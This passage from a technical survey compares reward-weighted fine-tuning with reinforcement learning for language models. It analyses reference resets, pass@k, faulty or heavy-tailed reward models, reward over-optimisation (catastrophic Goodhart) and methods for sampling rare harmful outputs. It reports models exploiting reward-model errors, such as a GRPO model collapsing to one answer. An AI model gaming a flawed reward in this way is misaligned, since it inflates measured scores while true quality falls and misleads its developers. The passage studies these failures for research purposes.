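Right-or-wrong rewards rule out this failure on a single prompt, because the average reward is then the probability of a right answer and can't rise while right answers become rarer. The failure can still happen across prompts, if improvement on most of them comes at the expense of others. Song and colleagues observed something like this on a path-finding task, where the model trained with GRPO got stuck answering "infeasible" to every grid. That answer is right whenever obstacles block every route, so it earned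 some reward while the model stopped exploring paths on the grids that had a route.

Reweighting solves the constructed problem easily. At $\beta=3\varepsilon/\log4$, the target gives the best response a probability of about two thirds and the second-best one third. Their reward weights are 4 and 1, and the second moment of the weights is 3, so 30 responses have an effective sample size of about 10. With a separate parameter for each response, the weighted likelihood is concave, so following its gradient can't lead to a false plateau. But the weights depend on a reward difference of $3\varepsilon$, so a learned reward model would have to be accurate at that scale.

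### Resetting the reference

Huang, Jiang and colleagues fix reinforcement learning by regularly replacing the reference model with the latest model. A strong KL penalty keeps each round close to its starting point, so good responses can't become much rarer before the next reset. If each round reaches its optimum exactly, reinforcement learning produces the same sequence of models as exact repeated reweighting. After $t$ rounds, its expected reward is within $\beta\log C/t$ of the maximum, where $C$ is the reference model's response coverage.

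Inexact rounds also work if the errors are small enough. The main theorem allows each round a KL error of at most $1/(64\,C\,T^2\log(eT))$ nats over $T$ rounds. The final gap in reward is then at most $\beta\log(2C)/T$, and on most prompts every intermediate model gives a best response at least half as often as the reference model did. With $C=6$ and 100 rounds, the tolerance is only about $5\times10^{-8}$ nats per round, whereas Huang, Jiang and colleagues note that practical runs often take only one to four gradient steps per batch. A run with larger errors may still succeed, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

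The simplified PPO from the discussion of coverage can meet these conditions. The numbers of updates and samples it needs both grow roughly in proportion to $C$. Strong regularisation keeps its whole-response policy ratios below a constant, but the constant in the proof is $e^8$, or about 3,000. In the analysis, clipping limits the statistical problems caused by large policy ratios, but it doesn't replace the KL penalty, which keeps the optimisation well behaved.

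The numerical illustration uses a modified version of the construction with exact gradients. REINFORCE took 7,364 updates to reach a reward of 0.99 with a fixed reference, 2,911 when the reference was reset every 100 updates, and 520 when it was reset every 10. Resets clearly helped, but the problem was chosen to show this, so the result isn't evidence of how much they help language models. Developers had already adopted resets, including for DeepSeek-R1.

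Even after the repair, the guarantee depends on the reference model's coverage. Huang, Jiang and colleagues aimed to match what best-of-$N$ already achieves by sampling from the original model. Their theory therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning can overcome poor coverage in general, although it doesn't rule this out on particular problems.

### Reinforcement learning as approximate maximum likelihood

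With right-or-wrong rewards, the two approaches are closer than their usual descriptions suggest. Let $\rho$ be the current model's success rate on a prompt, and let $\pi_\theta^+$ be its distribution over right answers only. Every right answer is $1/\rho$ times as likely under $\pi_\theta^+$ as under $\pi_\theta$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta^+\|\,\pi_\theta)=-\log\rho$$

Huang, Yan and colleagues use this identity to show that maximum likelihood on the model's successful responses maximises $\log\rho$, an objective Tajwar and colleagues had already proposed under the name MaxRL. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises $\rho$ itself. For a single prompt, the two gradients point in the same direction because $\nabla\log\rho=\nabla\rho/\rho$.

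When there are many prompts, maximum likelihood and reinforcement learning differ in how much weight they give the hard ones. If one prompt has a success rate of 1% and another has 50%, maximum likelihood increases the harder prompt's weight relative to the easier one's by a factor of 50, compared with reinforcement learning. GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group, increases it by a factor of about five.

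Expanding the logarithm shows where the approximation comes in:

$$\log\rho=-(1-\rho)-\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{2}-\frac{(1-\rho)^3}{3}-\cdots$$

The first term, $\rho-1$, is the reinforcement learning objective up to a constant. The quantity $(1-\rho)^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent attempts all fail, so maximum likelihood rewards success within two, three or more attempts as well as on the first. It therefore favors preserving a small chance of success on a hard prompt more strongly than reinforcement learning does.

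Here the right answers come from the current model. For stored right answers from the reference model, Jensen's inequality gives a bound instead:

$$\log\rho_\theta\;\ge\;\log\rho_{\text{ref}}+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}^+}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Fine-tuning on reward-filtered responses maximises a lower bound on the log of the reinforcement learning objective. The bound is exact at the start of training, and again if the model reaches the reference distribution restricted to right answers. In between, it is loose to the extent that some right answers have gained proportionally more probability than others.

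A model that always gives the same right answer gets the maximum reward, so reinforcement learning doesn't penalize it for losing other right answers the reference model gave. Filtered fine-tuning does, because the bound is then minus infinity. For graded rewards, no such simple identity connects the two objectives, and the exponentiated weights can again become extreme.

### Answers beyond the base model's reach

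If reinforcement learning can find solutions that the reference model would practically never produce, then reweighting that model's samples could not match it. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems at small $k$, but the base models overtook them at large $k$. They concluded that training had mostly made the models more reliable at producing solutions that the base models could already find.

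A simple case shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves half of them 60% of the time and never solves the others. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 30%, but pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

The exact target $\pi^*$ can't produce such a crossing on the prompts it was built for. With a reward of 1 for right answers, it multiplies the odds of success on every prompt by $\exp(1/\beta)$, so pass@k can't fall for any $k$. At $\beta=0.2$, it would raise the success rate on all 100 problems from 5% to 89%. A fall in pass@k on these prompts therefore means that training lowered the success rate on some of them, which $\pi^*$ would not have done. On new problems, the fall could also come from poor generalisation, which can affect weighted fine-tuning as much as reinforcement learning.

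Defenders of reinforcement learning argue that short training runs don't test its limits. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained for longer, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model, and reported success on problems that the base model failed at every attempt. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning can teach models new skills by combining old ones. Huang, Jiang and colleagues cite work on both sides and leave open the question of when training does more than amplify existing behaviour.

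Song and colleagues report large gains from a very low starting point. On a task about distances in a grid of zeros and ones, the base model's accuracy was 0.1%, both on first attempts and on second attempts after criticism. GRPO raised first-attempt accuracy to 12.5%, and training that also included the second attempts raised it to 95.0%. Even at 0.1% accuracy, one would expect a right answer about once in four batches of 256 responses. The result is good evidence that repeated training can build on rare successes, but not that those successes were outside the base model's reach.

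Pass@k also has problems as a measure of reach. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random would solve 63% of the problems within 1,000 attempts. A base model's success at large $k$ can therefore include lucky answers from bad reasoning, which checking the reasoning would help detect. A model that fails all 1,000 attempts at a problem may still have a success rate of one in 10,000, which only many more samples would reveal.

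On balance, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can reach responses that would never appear in a sample of practical size from the reference model, because early successes make later ones more likely. Repeated reweighting can do this too, but a single round can reach such responses only by generalising from the first sample.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A fair test would compare weighted likelihood and reinforcement learning with the same number of scored responses, the same reward model and the same final KL divergence from the reference model. The final KL should match because a method can often reach a higher reward just by moving further from the reference model. Matching it would require tuning $\beta$ separately for each method and measuring the divergence with the same low-variance estimator for both.

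An experiment could compare four methods, each with 10,000 prompts and 160,000 scored responses. The first would draw all 16 responses per prompt from the reference model and fit the weighted likelihood once. The second would reweight in four rounds of four responses per prompt, sampling each round from the latest model. The third would use reinforcement learning with fresh responses at every update and a fixed reference, and the fourth would also reset the reference. If the second method matched reinforcement learning and the first didn't, the advantage of reinforcement learning would come from moving the proposal rather than from the reward objective.

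A fifth group would isolate the effect of the KL direction by drawing fresh responses at every update and fitting a forward-KL loss with a baseline. Qu and colleagues' comparison of LPO with policy gradients is close to this part of the test, but it doesn't show whether a developer can generate and score the responses just once.

The test should cover both graded and right-or-wrong rewards, and both near and distant targets. An independent judge should score the outputs, and the researchers should also measure pass@k and the variety of correct answers. The most informative prompts would be those where none of the 16 reference responses was good, because results on them would show how much each method gains from generalisation and how much from samples that only an improved model could produce.

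## What reweighting does with wrong rewards and rare harmful outputs

The comparison so far has mostly assumed that the reward is correct. Real reward models make mistakes, so a closer fit to $\pi^*$ may not be better. A method that doesn't fully reach $\pi^*$ might also reproduce fewer of the reward model's mistakes. But small samples that miss rare good responses also miss rare harmful ones, so training may do little to prevent the harmful ones.

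### An error in the reward becomes a factor in the weight

A smaller $\beta$ amplifies errors in the reward (see the comparison with DPO). Scoring a response $e$ points too high multiplies its odds relative to any correctly scored response by $\exp(e/\beta)$. An error of 2 multiplies these odds by 7.4 at $\beta=1$ and by 55 at $\beta=0.5$.

In the four-response example, let the error of +2 fall on A, the worst and most common response.

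| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Target probability of A, correct scores | 15% | 1% |
| Target probability of A, faulty score | 57% | 39% |
| True mean reward, correct scores | 1.78 | 3.32 |
| True mean reward, faulty score | 0.90 | 2.04 |

At $\beta=1$, this one error removes most of the gain over the reference model's 0.72. Lowering $\beta$ to strengthen the weighting helps here, because D still has the highest score. If the error were +5, A would have the highest score, and a very small $\beta$ would produce a model that always gives the worst response.

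Reinforcement learning with the same reward and $\beta$ has the same optimum, so if it converges, the factor of $\exp(e/\beta)$ is still there. But each update contains the error itself, and the exponential effect builds up over many updates, so a developer who watches the outputs can stop partway.

Random errors do less damage than systematic ones. Suppose true rewards are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reward model adds independent normal noise with the same standard deviation. At a given $\beta$, the target's average true reward still rises by $\sigma^2/\beta$, as it would without noise, but its measured reward rises by another $\sigma^2/\beta$ that is only error. The KL divergence doubles and the second moment of the weights is squared. At $\sigma/\beta=2$, the second moment rises from 55 to about 3,000, so the developer needs far more samples for the same true improvement.

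### Heavy-tailed errors and an infinite Z

That calculation depends on normal errors, which have light tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. In that case $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$, because for any $t$

$$Z=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\exp(r/\beta)]\;\ge\;\exp(t/\beta)\,\Pr(r>t)$$

and the right-hand side grows without limit. The target distribution then doesn't exist, and the KL-regularised objective has no maximum. Self-normalised weights would give no sign of this, since they always sum to one.

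Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty gives no protection in this case. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any mean reward and any KL divergence above zero, some model achieves that reward at that divergence. They construct such a model by making extremely high scores slightly more common and leaving most outputs alone.

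For example, suppose the probability of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ for all $t\ge1$. A model that produces scores above 1,000 in 1% of its responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises the mean score by about 15 with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.15 nats. With a threshold of one million and a rate of one in 100,000, the gain is the same and the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, the model is no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

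They also analyse keeping only responses whose reward exceeds a threshold, which is reweighting with weights of 0 and 1. If the error in the reward is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true quality, the average quality of the selected responses falls back to the reference average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the average quality can grow without limit.

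The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true quality is standard normal and the reward model is exact except on responses within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds normal noise with variance 4. The noise is unbiased and light-tailed, yet more than 99% of the responses that score above 4 come from this middle group. They state that average quality among selected responses tends to 0 as the threshold rises. A direct calculation from the normal densities gives a limit of 1, but either way stricter selection can't push average quality beyond the middle group's range.

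Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and the scores looked approximately normal. Results for random strings of tokens were less clear but consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove it, and a search can't cover every possible text.

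A bounded reward keeps $Z$ finite. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* that if rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the target changes no response's log-probability by more than $R/\beta$. The four-response example has $R=4$, so at $\beta=1$ no probability can change by more than a factor of 55. Clipping an unbounded reward has the same effect but can introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, where clipping would remove the incentive to account for very large gains and losses.

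### Does a small sample protect against a faulty reward?

Suppose the reference model produces a worthless response once in 100,000 draws, and the reward model scores it 20. If we add this response to the four in the example, the exact target at $\beta=1$ gives it 99.9% of the probability. Soft best-of-16 gives it at most 0.016%, because no response can become more than $N$ times as likely as under the reference model. The same bound therefore limits both the improvement from a small sample (at most $\log N$ nats) and the damage from a wrong reward.

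This protection doesn't cover errors on common responses such as A, which appears in nearly every sample. It also weakens when developers update the proposal to reach rare good responses, because the updates can make rare bad responses more likely too. Each round of 16 responses can multiply the bad response's probability by up to 16, so after four rounds it could be as high as 66%.

Huang, Block and colleagues instead change the penalty. Their rejection sampling method penalises chi-squared divergence at generation time, and they prove that it achieves the best reward possible in their framework. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$, the optimal weight is $\max\{0,(r-\lambda)/\beta\}$, where $\lambda$ makes the weights average 1. The weight grows linearly with the reward, so at $\beta=1$ the worthless response gets about 0.02% of the probability even with unlimited samples. However,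 this also favours good rare responses less, so D gets about 4%, compared with 17% under the exponential target.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse soft best-of-$N$ when a faulty proxy $\hat r$ replaces the true reward $r^*$. For rewards between 0 and $R$, they bound the regret, which is the gap in true reward between the best possible response and the method's average output:

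$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\beta}\Big(\sqrt{C_{\hat r}}+\sqrt{C_{r^*}}\Big)+2R\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\Big(1+\frac{C_{\hat r}-1}{N}\Big)}+\beta\log C_{r^*}$$

$C_{\hat r}$ and $C_{r^*}$ are the expected numbers of reference draws needed to see a top response under the proxy reward and the true reward, respectively. The error measure $\varepsilon_\beta$ is close to the mean squared error when $\beta$ is large and approaches the largest squared error as $\beta$ goes to zero. Raising $\beta$ therefore shrinks the first term and increases the last, so an intermediate $\beta$ can give a smaller bound than ordinary best-of-$N$.

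A lower bound on regret would be stronger evidence, since comparing two upper bounds doesn't establish which method does better. These bounds can also be very loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every score is wrong by 0.05, and top responses appear once in 100 draws, the first term alone is 1, the full range of the reward. The bound also falls as $N$ grows, so it can't explain why extra samples sometimes make the output worse.

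Aminian and colleagues generated responses to adversarial prompts with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, selected among them with a strong or a weak reward model, and used a language model to judge true quality. With the weak reward model, best-of-$N$ got worse at large $N$, and softer selection reduced the decline.

### Errors where reference samples are rare

The counterargument is that reweighting favours rare responses, and the discussion of coverage showed that their scores can be badly wrong. Annotators mostly label common responses, so the reward model has seen few examples of rare ones. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the effect. A model's average reward error is at most

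$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\times\;\text{root-mean-square error on the training data}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures the divergence of the model's outputs from the reward model's training data. If those data came from the reference model and the aligned model matches $\pi^*$, the multiplier is the square root of the second moment of the reward weights. In the four-response example, it is 2 at $\beta=1$ and 7 at $\beta=0.5$. With normal rewards and $\sigma/\beta=4$, it is about 3,000.

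Differences between the labelled prompts and those in actual use can increase the multiplier further, by a factor of 2.6 if one type of prompt makes up 1% of the labelled data but 25% of actual use.

One advantage of single-round reweighting is that it needs reward scores only for reference responses, on which the reward model is accurate on average, whereas reinforcement learning needs scores for whatever the changing model produces. But the largest weights still go to the rarest of those reference responses, and a response can score highly partly because the reward model overrates it.

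*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses importance weights to correct the reward model instead. A reward model of limited capacity cannot fit all responses equally well, and ordinary training finds the best fit for responses from the starting model. Once the language model has changed, a different fit would be better. The paper's method, OCRM, retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, weighting each pair by the same product of policy ratios as IS-DPO, so it needs no new responses or labels for this step. Reinforcement learning then continues with the new reward model, and the latest language model becomes the reference for the KL penalty. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored outputs above the dataset's own responses after three such stages. That larger model also supplied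 the training labels.

| Task and model | Starting model | DPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

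OCRM performs best in every row, although only the first row averages several runs. It is less clear that the importance weights are responsible. To control variance, Ackermann and colleagues cap each pair's probability ratio at 10 and raise it to the power 0.001. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely then keeps about 90% of its weight, and no pair's weight rises by more than about 0.2%, so the weighted data are almost the same as the original.

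In a separate test with one run per method, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Updating the KL reference without retraining the reward model raised this to 67.5%, and full OCRM reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. Most of the gain therefore came from the new KL reference. Some of the rest could come just from training a fresh reward model, which makes different mistakes from the old one. A run with an exponent of 0, which gives every pair equal weight, would test this, but the smallest exponent in the paper's comparison is 0.001.

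### Harmful outputs that a sample never contains

Even when the reward model is right, a harmful output may be too rare to sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produce a harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples. If the rate is one in a million, a system that answers a billion queries will produce about 1,000 such outputs, but a training set of 10,000 prompts with 16 responses each has a 15% chance of containing at least one.

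If we add a harmful response to the four-response example, with a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of −10, the exact target at $\beta=1$ makes it about 72,000 times rarer. The target is fine, but training barely penalizes a model that fails to match it. Leaving the harmful response at one in a million adds only about 1 millionth of a nat to forward KL and 10 millionths to reverse KL.

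When all weights are positive, a harmful response becomes less likely only because other responses gain probability. In a model with a separate logit for each response, once the model fits the common responses, halving a probability of one in a million takes about a million gradient steps at a learning rate of 1. Real networks can reduce it faster by generalising from similar bad responses. Subtracting a baseline gives negative weights to low-scoring responses, but only to those in the sample.

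### Sampling harmful outputs on purpose

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, use importance sampling to look for bad outputs. Their method, RePULSe, defines a second target that favours low rewards:

$$\sigma_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\exp(-r(x,y)/\beta)$$

This has the same form as $\pi^*$, but with the sign of the reward reversed and the current model in place of the reference model. In the example at $\beta=1$, the frequency of the harmful response rises from one draw in a million to about one in 30.

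Sampling from $\sigma_\theta$ directly is intractable, so Zhao and colleagues train another language model as the proposal and correct its samples with self-normalised weights. They fit the proposal by forward KL because they want it to cover many kinds of bad output. They train the main model with an ordinary reinforcement learning update plus a term that lowers the log-probability of the bad samples, and they keep training the proposal as the main model changes. The term for bad samples does not require reinforcement learning, so a developer could add it to a weighted likelihood.

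The first experiment used DistilGPT2, a small language model, with a single prompt and outputs of at most two tokens. This made it possible to compute the exact probability of a listed swear word. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then nearly stopped. RePULSe continued to reduce it, reaching a much lower level with almost the same average reward.

The larger experiments used language models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts, and outputs of up to 20 and 100 tokens. An output counted as bad if its score fell below a low threshold. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per update, so Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many updates as the other methods to keep the number of samples equal. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average return and bad outputs, though for the smaller model only at low rates of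 bad output. In a test with 10 prompts, it also appeared to resist an automated attack that adds a misleading suffix to the prompt.

These results support the method but don't establish that it works for outputs as rare as one in a million. The smaller model was evaluated on 10 runs of 50,000 responses each, which would contain a one-in-a-million output about half the time at most. Zhao and colleagues used strong KL penalties so that training would nearly converge. With weaker penalties, RePULSe did worse than standard methods trained for twice as long. They expect the search to become harder when the starting model is already safe, because the proposal then has few bad outputs to learn from. If the method succeeds, it also produces a second model trained to be harmful, which someone could steal or leak.

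Measuring such low rates is itself a sampling problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* samples from a deliberately unsafe model and reweights the results. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a proposal by sampling only from the original model and repeatedly shifting the sampling budget towards partial responses that seem likely to become harmful.

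### How to tell whether reweighting over-optimises less

Over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls, can also happen without reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that DPO and similar methods follow the same curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Quality changes by $d(a-b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, so it rises, peaks and then falls as $d$ grows.

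Comparing methods at equal KL is necessary but can mislead. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning both improves and over-optimises more slowly per nat of KL than best-of-$n$, while the relationship between the reward model's score and true reward is similar for both. A method that moves the model away from the reference in ways unrelated to the reward can therefore look safer at a given KL. Comparing methods at different KLs can also mislead. Nguyen and colleagues say their importance weights effectively resolve over-optimisation, but IS-DPO also stayed much closer to the reference model than its competitors, which may explain part of the result.

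The experiment proposed at the end of the previous section could settle the question if the researchers trained the reward model on labelled reference responses and varied $\beta$ and the length of training. They would compare true quality at equal reward-model score as well as at equal KL. If reweighting had higher true quality than reinforcement learning in both comparisons, it would over-optimise less. If its advantage disappeared when reinforcement learning stopped earlier, that advantage would come from optimising less.

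Repeating the experiment with 4, 16, 64 and 1,000 responses per prompt would test whether the estimator's weakness protects it. If so, the advantage should shrink as the sample grows. The experiment should also use a rare-event method to estimate how often each model produces harmful outputs, because two models with the same average quality can differ a thousandfold in that rate.
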